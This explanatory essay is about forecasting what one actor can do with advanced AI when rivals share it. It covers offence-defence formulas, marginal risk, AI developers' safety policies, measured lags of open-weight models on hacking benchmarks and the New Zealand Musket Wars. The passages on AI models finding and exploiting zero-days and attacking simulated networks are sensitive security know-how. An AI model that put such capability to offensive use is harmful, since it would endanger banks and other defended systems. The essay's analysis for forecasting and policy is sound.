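# Forecasting what one actor can do with advanced technology when others have the same technology

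## Why a forecast about one actor needs everyone else in it

Forecasts about advanced technology often ask what one actor could do with it. The actor may be a criminal group, a company, a state or an AI system acting on its own. The answer depends on how powerful the technology is, but just as much on who else has it by then and what they do with it.

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal from banks and has an AI model that is very good at hacking. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 assessment, that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender does not is called a *zero-day*.

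How much the group can steal depends on who else has the model. If nobody else has it, banks and software makers look for flaws the way they always did, and a zero-day that the group finds in March may still work in October. The group can go from bank to bank, and a forecast of very large thefts looks reasonable. If the banks and the companies that write their software also have the model, they run it on their own code before release and on their network logs to spot intruders. The group is as skilled as before, but many of the flaws it would have found are gone, and it probably steals much less.

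A *forecast with others held fixed* assumes that one actor gets the technology and everyone else stays as they were. A *forecast with shared access* assumes that rivals, institutions and the public also get it, at the times and in the amounts they are likely to have it. Timing and amounts matter because actors who share a technology rarely have equal access to it.

The group's *absolute capability*, measured against a fixed standard such as the number of flaws it finds in one particular version of a program, rises by the same amount in both forecasts. Its *relative capability*, what it can do compared with its opponents or competitors, rises steeply if it alone has the model but may hardly change if everyone has it. For a goal with no opponent, such as proving a theorem, a forecaster needs to consider only absolute capability, and holding others fixed does little harm. Forecasts about theft,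 war or market share must also consider relative capability, because the outcome depends on what opponents or competitors can do.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first holder to others. The *lag* is the time between the first actor gaining a capability and another matching it, and the *lead* is the first actor's advantage in capability during that time. The lag is measured in months, and the lead in a unit of capability such as flaws found per week. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others is a *decisive strategic advantage*. In AI, the lag depends a good deal on how developers release their models. Anyone can download, run and modify an *open-weight model*, whose parameters are public. Users can reach a *closed model* only through its developer's service or a licensed host, so the developer can turn customers away.

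Defenders can also have the lead. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", what may be a brief period in which AI gives an advantage to those who protect computer systems. If that is right, a forecast that assumes only criminals have the strong model is wrong about who has the advantage first.

### A simple formula

The *offence-defence balance* is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a given chance or degree of success. It varies between kinds of conflict. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. They also think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

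To put numbers on such a contest, forecasters can use a *contest success function*, a formula that gives an attacker's expected success from what the attacker and the defender each invest. In its simplest form the attacker's chance is

A / (A + D)

where A is the attacker's strength and D the defender's. Each is a single number that lumps together skill, tools, staff and money, which is crude, but it is enough to show how far apart the two kinds of forecast can lie.

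| Situation | A | D | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the technology | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Only the attacker becomes ten times stronger | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Both become ten times stronger | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Attacker ten times stronger, defender three times | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Attacker three times stronger, defender ten times | 3 | 10 | 23% |

Real banks stop nearly every attempt, so a more realistic starting point might be A = 1 and D = 99, which gives a 1% chance. If the group alone becomes ten times stronger, its chance rises to about 9%. If both sides become ten times stronger, it stays at 1%. A forecast that holds everyone else fixed would then be about nine times too high.

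The formula guarantees the return to the starting point, because multiplying A and D by the same number never changes the result. More general contest success functions do not guarantee this. In practice, there are several reasons to expect that the effects will not cancel exactly.

The simplest of these is timing. Suppose the two sides start out equal, and the defenders become ten times stronger six months after the group does. The group's chance is then 91% for the first half of the year and 50% for the second, an average of about 70%. The group also keeps an advantage if the defenders gain less strength than it does. For example, a bank that can afford to run the model on only part of its software may end up in the 77% row. Even after a bank has the model, fixing its software takes time if staff must test every repair before installing it.

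Even when both sides grow at the same time and by the same factor, the balance between attack and defence can shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, give the example of two armies on a long border that both double in size. While numbers are low, the extra soldiers mostly help the attacker, who can send more of them through thinly guarded stretches. Once the defender has enough soldiers to cover the whole border, further growth helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect software flaws to follow the same pattern. Better search tools would at first let attackers find flaws that defenders have missed, but with enough searching defenders would find every flaw and leave nothing to exploit. If so, a technology that both sides have could make the world worse in the short run and safer later, and a forecaster has to say which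 stage applies. They are modest about how well anyone can do this, noting that before the First World War most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance far towards defence.

Finally, some harms require only one success among many attempts, and a defence that stops 99% of attempts will more likely than not fail at least once in 100.

The opposite mistake is to assume that shared access always restores the old balance, for example that nothing changes because the banks will have the model too. This is probably as common as the first mistake, though that is only an impression. Forecasters who hold others fixed assume that D doesn't grow, while those who expect everything to cancel assume that it grows as much as A. Both groups use a convenient guess for the growth of D when they could have tried to estimate it.

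### Stating the question

Many disagreements about what an actor could do with AI are about which question to answer. The answer to "Could criminals use AI to rob banks?" is yes, but that answer is useless. A forecastable question has to specify the actor, the goal, the opponent, the date and the comparison. For example, how likely is a group of ten people with a budget of $1 million to steal at least $50 million from one of the world's hundred largest banks by the end of 2027, compared with the same group using only the tools of 2024?

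AI companies have had to write questions of this sort into their safety rules, and the wording shows how much each part matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide which models need special safeguards, has a threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons. The actor is a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, the goal is to create a known threat, and the comparison is with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the equivalent document from the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for novel weapons that concerns a much stronger actor, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Its example of a comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

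In forecasting questions about what one actor can do, the opponent is the easiest part to leave vague. A model meets OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking if it can produce working zero-day exploits in many "hardened" critical systems without human help. But a system that was hard to break into in 2025 may be easy to break into in 2027, or much harder if its owners have spent the time checking it with a strong model. So the threshold partly measures capability relative to defenders, though it appears to measure absolute capability, and a model that meets it could later stop meeting it without having changed.

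### Marginal risk

Researchers use *marginal risk* to mean the risk a technology adds to what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the term common in AI with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which gives a framework for assessing how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. They argued that a model's ability to describe a dangerous pathogen proves little about the risk it adds if the same description is on the internet.

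Their method has six steps. The analyst first names the threat and who might carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open-weight models. Next, the analyst presents evidence that the models add to that risk. The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including with the same models, which brings the method close to a forecast with shared access. Finally, the analyst states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they were careful not to say that those studies were wrong.

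Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without consent. People had long been able to make such fakes with Photoshop, but open-weight models, many of which run on a phone, let non-experts make them of a specific person, and defending against them looked hard. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open-weight models.

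The finding about software flaws has aged. Kapoor and colleagues stated in February 2024 that it assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically as models improved. None of these assumptions can safely be carried forward. Two years later, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cited analyses by AI companies that found criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations, and Astra came after that. The framework is still useful because its last step told readers what to recheck, but the finding of "low" can't be relied on without that recheck.

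A deeper difficulty is that the marginal risks of separate releases may not add up to the total increase in risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some kind of serious attack has a 1% chance per year with the tools of 2021. Four companies then release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and the chance rises to 5%. Any one model adds almost nothing to the risk in a world that already has the other three, because an attacker whom one company turns away can go to another. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even though together they have made the attack five times as likely as it was in 2021. Marginal risk is the right measure for a company deciding whether one more release changes anything, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the world has become, so a forecaster should report the absolute risk as well.

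### Safety rules that depend on competitors

The safety rules of leading AI companies now depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework normally requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with dangerous capabilities. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause drew criticism when it appeared in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). This is understandable, because although OpenAI must remain more careful than the least careful developer, how far it may lower its safeguards still depends on that developer's. The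 wording may change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic has gone further in building competitors into its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did, although Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that they always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The version in force since July 2026 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to do alone. Anthropic's reasoning relies on a forecast that assumes other developers have the same technology. It argues that if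 one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The policy then sets conditions on arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic finds that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the risk report needs explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission. The policy also commits Anthropic to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small, which partly addresses the problem of the four companies.

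An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in particular competitive situations, mostly for models that can automate AI research:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
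| One competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The appendix does not cover the case that should worry a forecaster most, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. The policy promises no delay in that case, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in cases outside the appendix. Pauses do happen. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

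Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. That word fits a rival's model only if the company's own conduct has no influence on it. If a release prompts the rival to hurry, or to relax its own safeguards under a clause like OpenAI's, then the company has caused part of the background risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, makes its verdict on the new policy depend partly on how other companies react.

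For the criminal group at the start, the consequence is concrete. How much help it can get from a closed model depends on the developer's safeguards, and those depend in part on what competitors have already released. A forecaster who holds the competitors fixed may therefore get the group's own capability wrong, as well as the strength of the banks. Once the question is clear, the work goes in this order:

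1. Estimate who else will have the technology, when, and how much of it.
2. Estimate what the lead is worth in the meantime, and whether it will shrink or grow.
3. Predict how rivals will react.
4. Work out whether the shared technology favours attack or defence.
5. Allow for the time defenders need.
6. Count the attackers, if one success is enough.
7. Combine the estimates and test them.

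## Estimating who else will have the technology, when, and how much of it

A forecaster can begin by listing the actors who could affect the outcome. For the criminal group these are the banks, the companies that write their software, the police and other criminals. Each may have several ways to get the technology, which include developing it, stealing it, copying it from its outputs, using an open release, or waiting until the price falls far enough. Copying an AI model from its outputs, known as *distillation*, means training a new model on answers collected from an existing one. Few actors can use all five routes. A large state might, but a gang of ten people will not train a leading model from scratch and probably has to wait for an open release or a lower price.

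The next step is to estimate a yearly rate for each route, which is roughly how often it would deliver the technology if it could do so again and again. Past cases can supply the number. If rivals stole comparable technologies three times in a combined twelve years of trying, the rate for theft is 3/12, or 0.25 a year. If they never succeeded, the rate is still not zero, and a common rough choice is to count half a success. As long as the routes are independent, the rates add:

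total rate = rate of route 1 + rate of route 2 + ...

expected wait in years = 1 / total rate

chance of having it within t years = 1 − e^(−total rate × t)

Suppose a rival can get the technology only by developing it, at a constant rate of 0.5 a year, so the expected wait is two years. If the rival can also steal it, at the same rate, the total rate is 1 a year and the expected wait falls to one year. The chance that the rival has the technology within twelve months rises from 39% to 63%.

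Forecasters can easily underestimate how fast a technology will spread if they look only at the most likely route. If there are five routes, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected wait is five years for any one route but only one year for the first of the five.

### When the rates do not add

Adding the rates of different routes gives too high a total if one event opens several of them. A single break-in at an AI company, for example, might give a rival both the model and the notes on how to train it. If a forecaster enters 0.5 per year for theft and 0.5 per year for faster development, and both numbers stand for that same break-in, the sum implies an expected wait of one year when the correct figure is two. The forecaster can avoid this by listing the break-in once, with its own rate, and then estimating who would get what from it.

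The same mistake is larger when there are many actors. Suppose four rivals could each develop the technology at a rate of 0.25 a year, and someone might also release it openly, at a rate of 0.5 a year. One open release would give the technology to all four, so it should be counted once. The total rate is then 4 × 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.5 a year, and the first rival should have the technology after eight months on average. Counting the release separately for each rival gives 4 × 0.75 = 3 a year, or four months. In a third of cases the open release comes first and all four get the technology on the same day, so there is no period in which only one of them has caught up.

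Some routes only work in combination. A thief can do little with a stolen model without enough chips to run it, so if thefts occur at a rate of 0.5 a year and the thief has a 40% chance of having enough chips, the rate of thefts that produce a usable model is 0.2 a year.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is rarely true of development. A programme that needs at least three years of work can't succeed in its first month, and its chances improve as it builds factories and trains staff. Estimates can be wrong by years even when governments work hard on them, as American intelligence found with the first Soviet atomic bomb.

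### Having a technology and using it

If we estimate that a bank will have access to the strong model by March, it may still not be using the model by then. Its staff first have to connect the model to the bank's systems, satisfy the lawyers and learn which of its warnings to trust. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used open-weight models and 71% used closed ones, but the open models reached production, meaning real use in a product or service, 12 percentage points less often. Only 17% of respondents complained that the models were not good enough. More named computing costs, security and compliance, and maintenance.

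In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed *adoption-capacity theory*, which explains who adopts a military innovation by its financial cost and by how much an organisation must change its recruitment, training and operations to use it. An innovation that is cheap and requires little organisational change should spread quickly. If it is expensive but requires little change, rich states adopt it and others look for allies who have it. If it is cheap but requires major organisational change, new and flexible groups may adopt it before established ones do, and an old power can lose its advantage even though it could afford the innovation.

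It is fairly easy to estimate in advance how much money an organisation has, but hard to estimate how flexible it is. Horowitz tested the theory partly on suicide bombing, which costs little but which many armed groups found hard to accept. He used a group's age as a sign of how rigid it was. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on diplomatic history and international security, objected that age does not fit the management research behind the theory and that size would be a better measure. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because if nobody can tell beforehand which organisations are flexible, the theory can be used to explain almost any pattern of adoption afterwards.

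Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the main obstacle comes earlier, in building the weapon at all. They say many scholars, Horowitz among them, treat copying weapons as easy because it was easy a century ago. In 1905 Japan's navy consisted mostly of British-built warships, and by 1913 it had two battleships that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts. Weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and the software of American fighters grew from 1,000 lines in the F-4 of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Every part has to work with the others, and much of the knowledge of how to achieve this is in the heads and habits of thousands of people, so a spy can't easily steal it. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal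 Its Way*, that China had spent over $20 billion on jet engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

The record since then is mixed. *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology* (Cliff, 2021) reports that China's J-10 fighter became operational 27 years after the comparable American F-16, but its stealth fighter, the J-20, came only 12 years after the F-22. If complexity alone determined the lag, it should have grown. Two aircraft are thin evidence, and an aircraft can enter service without matching the performance of the one it was modeled on, which is what Gilli and Gilli care about. Still, the simplest reading is that complexity makes catching up hard, but a rival with a growing industrial base can do it faster each time. On that reading, a forecaster would assume that the rate at which a rival develops the technology itself rises over the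 years.

Instead of copying advanced weapons, a state can buy ones that it could never build. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade.

Their view of drones has held up less well. In the interview with Gady, Mauro Gilli said the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away because reliable drones were hard to build and easy to counter. A few years later, Russia and Ukraine were using enormous numbers of drones against each other, many of them small and cheap, unlike the large American aircraft at the centre of the earlier debate. Gilli and Gilli may have been right that few states could copy the best drones, but an army that needs a thousand adequate drones doesn't have to copy the best ones. A forecaster should therefore decide what level of capability the actor needs before estimating when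 the actor will have it.

Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or the computer, most benefits the country that spreads it through the most industries, even if another country invented it or leads in making it. Spreading a technology this widely takes decades and, in Ding's view, depends heavily on ordinary technical training. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best chemists, but the United States trained far more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories, and the American economy pulled ahead.

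The three theories partly answer different questions, and which is most useful for AI depends on whether the forecast is about building a model or using a finished one. The argument of Gilli and Gilli applies well to training a leading model and to making the chips it runs on. It hardly applies to a finished model, which is a file that can be copied with no loss of quality. Once someone has stolen or released the model, others can copy it without the tacit knowledge of the people who trained it, so Horowitz and Ding become the better guides. Horowitz's theory suggests that a small criminal group will start using an open-weight model sooner than an old bank with many layers of approval. Ding's work adds that a few large banks with excellent security teams don't make a country safe, because thousands of small firms also need someone competent to run the model for them. For finished models,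 I think the forecaster should give most weight to Horowitz for the first year or two and to Ding after that.

### How far open-weight models lag

Most actors get the technology mainly through open release, and several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Each group scores an open-weight model, then looks for the date when a closed model first reached that score.

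The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the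 open models, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

AISI warned in July that the next step might take longer, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April. At first this looked right. The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved it in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

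Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, on three new simulated networks and concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and published the weights in November, about five months after. On one small network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). A difference of one run could easily be chance. None of the networks had people defending it, and neither model broke into the hardest one, though two newer OpenAI models had.

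The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on that index, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief* and note that some are based on only a few tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162).

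Epoch's figure looks worse for open models than AISI's, in large part because the two count back from different dates. AISI starts from the open model's release, and Epoch from the date of its comparison in October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, had given the model to selected security partners by mid-August. Counting back from mid-August instead of October gives a lag of four or five months.

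*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag both on a fixed date and on the day its weights came out. On an index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 matched the level that the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. On the day its weights came out, the lag was 64 days. For Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, the lags were 177 and 175 days, which are close because its weights had come out only two days before 3 December.

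| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag at release | Lag on a later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | |
| Barry, October 2026 | Index of hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Attacks on new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4–5 months | |
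| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

Hacking ability also seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out, yet it failed every one of NIST's hardest exploit tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trains on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible, but the barrier can't be a lasting one, because Kimi K3.1 Pro did so well a few months later. It did so even though Moonshot had deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before publishing it, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

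On other general measures, Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months since January 2026, and Mozilla calculated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. A lag in time can be converted into a lead in capability. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can.

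All of these figures come from comparing models that developers have released or at least shown to testers. A developer's own staff may have a stronger model months before anyone else, so others may be further behind the developer than these figures indicate.

The measured lags are too regular to fit a constant rate. With an average wait of 5.5 months, or about 2.2 releases a year, a constant rate would imply a 17% chance of an equal open-weight model within a month and an 11% chance of waiting more than a year. The hacking lags have mostly been between 4 and 10 months. It is therefore better to forecast open release as a range of dates and use constant rates for less regular routes such as theft. If the open release comes after 5.5 months and theft has a rate of 0.5 a year, there is about a 20% chance that theft happens first.

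A forecaster would then estimate that criminals will have models as capable as December 2026's best closed models between roughly April and October 2027, plus some time to set them up. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to reach that level in 2027.

### The same model in different amounts

Two actors with the same model can have very different capabilities, because one may run a thousand copies and the other only one. The weights of a leading open model are free, but actors have to pay for the hardware to run it. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of a general index, and the best model that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An actor with one chip therefore gets a weaker model as well as fewer copies.

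Falling prices help poorer actors catch up. By Mozilla's figures, the lowest price of a model as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or about threefold each year. At that rate, an actor who can afford only a tenth of the current price would wait about two years. But prices can also rise. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled its price for output.

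Whether an actor on a small, fixed budget ever catches up depends on what the forecaster measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer who spends the same amount on training every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The paper proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers, the gap eventually shrinks to nothing. On a measure without a limit, the gap stays or grows unless the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.

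The same models can seem to both converge and diverge. Suppose, for example, that both developers start with an error rate of 10%, and that the error rate falls with the square root of effective computing power. Each year, this power triples for the small developer and grows ninefold for the large one.

| | Small developer's errors | Large developer's errors | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
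| Start | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1 |
| After 2 years | 3.3% | 1.1% | 2.2 points | 3 |
| After 4 years | 1.1% | 0.12% | 1.0 point | 9 |

After the second year, the small developer is catching up in percentage points. But for a task in which every error does serious harm, it is falling further behind, with nine times as many errors as its rival. The criminal group's forecast also depends on what is measured. A group with modest means may eventually find nearly all the flaws in one old program, because their number is limited, but there is no comparable limit on how many new programs a richer actor can search.

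The unequal distribution of chips makes this important for states. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries had the same model and used all their chips to run it, the United States could run about seven copies for each Chinese one. This ratio is only a rough guide to what either state could do, since data centres in one country serve customers in others, and no government can put every chip on its territory to work on one task. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate the share that the actor could command.

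The number of chips a small criminal group has may hardly matter. Martin reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's simulated networks cost about $42, so $10,000 would pay for more than 200. Attacks on real networks with defenders would cost more, perhaps much more, but a group hoping to steal millions could still afford many attempts. Computing power matters far more for work that needs a huge number of runs, such as AI research or checking all the software that a country's banks depend on.

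Finally, the estimate should record whether someone else can take the technology away. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. Actors can also lose access for just one purpose. In December, for example, Anthropic announced a block on codebreaking work with Claude that would apply to every customer.

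A developer or its government can cut off access to a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that has been downloaded. A European bank that relied on Mythos for its defence in June could have lost access overnight, while a criminal with a downloaded model would still have had it. A forecast should therefore treat hosted access as revocable and include a separate yearly probability of losing it.

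## Estimating what a temporary lead is worth

Once a forecaster has a range of dates by which others will catch up, the next thing to estimate is how much the first holder can gain before then, and how much of it the holder will keep. For gains that build up steadily, a rough formula is

lasting gain = w × g × (L − s) × k

where w is the chance that the holder is willing to use its lead, g the extra gain per month while it does, L the lag in months, s the months the holder needs before it has enough of the technology to act, and k the share of the gain that survives after rivals catch up. If s is longer than L, the gain is zero.

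Suppose the criminal group gets the strong model six months before the banks and needs two months to set it up. It then steals an extra $3 million a month for the remaining four months and keeps 70% of it, because the police recover the rest. The group is certainly willing, so the lead is worth 1 × $3 million × 4 × 0.7, or $8.4 million. If the banks catch up after three months instead of six, the group has only one useful month and the lead is worth $2.1 million, a quarter as much.

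Estimating useful time from the average lag is unsafe. If a group needs five months to set up, a lag of exactly six months leaves it one useful month. But if the lag is equally likely to be one month or eleven, the average is still six, while the useful time is either zero or six months, which averages three.

The formula treats g as constant, though opponents often adapt before they have the technology. It also works poorly for all-or-nothing goals such as conquest, where partial progress may be worth very little. In such cases the forecaster has to estimate the chance that the holder finishes before the lag ends. Past leads provide some evidence about these quantities.

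### The Musket Wars

Between about 1818 and 1840, the Māori tribes (*iwi*) of New Zealand fought a long series of wars in which muskets became steadily more common. Ngāpuhi, an iwi in the far north, lived around the Bay of Islands, the harbour that European ships used most. According to *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022), this gave Ngāpuhi a near monopoly on the gun trade.

Ngāpuhi's first few muskets did them little good. In 1807 or 1808, Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional weapons ambushed a Ngāpuhi force, attacked while its musketeers were reloading, and won. Two brothers of the future Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika died in the battle. Ballara (1990) writes in *Hongi Hika* that later campaigns convinced Hongi that muskets were useful in sufficient numbers.

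It took Hongi more than ten years to get muskets in those numbers. Bentley (1997) reports in *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* that one Ngāpuhi war party in 1818 had 800 men and 35 muskets. Visitors estimated that there were 500 muskets in the Bay of Islands in 1820 and between 1,000 and 2,000 a year later. Hongi brought about 300 of these, having traded most of the gifts he received in England for guns in Sydney on his way home.

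Hongi then attacked one iwi after another. In 1821 he brought about 1,000 muskets against Ngāti Pāoa, who had about 100. In 1822 he attacked the Waikato tribes at Mātakitaki, where they lost perhaps 1,500 people by NZHistory's estimate, many of them in a panicked rush to escape the shooting. In 1823 he defeated Te Arawa, who reputedly had a single musket. Even so, Ngāpuhi's advantage in battle was smaller than their advantage in muskets. The guns were cheap, inaccurate and prone to misfire. Both Ngāti Pāoa and Te Arawa charged and drove the attackers back before Hongi recovered with a wedge formation that Māori had used long before they had guns.

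The other iwi could buy muskets from the same traders. Keane, in *Musket wars*, puts the price of one musket in 1820 at 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Ngāpuhi's lead helped them buy more guns, because they put thousands of captives to work growing food and dressing flax to pay for them. But each campaign also gave every iwi within reach a strong reason to buy. Sydney merchants shipped 5,888 muskets to New Zealand in 1831 alone. Bentley finds that Ngāpuhi and Ngāti Toa each had about one musket per warrior by 1830, and that Ngāti Hauā and Ngāi Te Rangi were fully armed by 1831 and Waikato by 1832.

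Ngāpuhi dominance had ended well before that, by 1825, according to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*. This is the most useful fact in the case for a forecaster, because the lead lost most of its value at least five years before the lag was over. One reason is that rivals could inflict heavy enough losses to deter an attack without having as many guns. They also rebuilt their fortified villages, or *pā*. Keane describes an outer fence that slowed a charge and an inner one through which the defenders fired from a trench. Ngāpuhi also could not keep thousands of farmers and fishermen at war. NZHistory reports that their 1823 expedition had 3,000 men and their 1825 expedition had 350. Muskets probably also became less frightening as more people faced them and survived. Ngāpuhi war parties lost to southern iwi in 1828, 1831 and 1832.

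Most of the harm was permanent. Keane puts the likely toll at around 20,000 deaths from direct and indirect causes, in a population that NZHistory puts at perhaps 100,000. Yet Ngāpuhi kept almost no territory, because Hongi fought mainly to avenge old defeats and, as Ballara points out, did not try to occupy the land of those he beat. The iwi he attacked fled or went to war with others further south, and groups that armed later made some of the largest lasting gains. Ngāti Toa, whom Waikato had driven from their home, took the Kāpiti coast and much of the upper South Island. The colonial Native Land Court later fixed tribal boundaries as they stood in 1840, so whoever held land in that year generally kept it.

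An actor can also keep its lead over one opponent after the others have caught up. In 1835, when most Māori tribes on the New Zealand mainland had guns, two of them sailed to the Chatham Islands and conquered the Moriori, who had none.

Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to muskets. Ballara argued in a later book that the wars would have happened without them, though with fewer deaths. Potatoes, another import, fed long expeditions, and because women and slaves could grow them, men were free to go. The casualty figures are also uncertain. Some accounts give 1,000 Ngāti Whātua dead at the battle of Te Ika-a-ranganui in 1825, but Hongi himself said 100.

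### The American atomic monopoly

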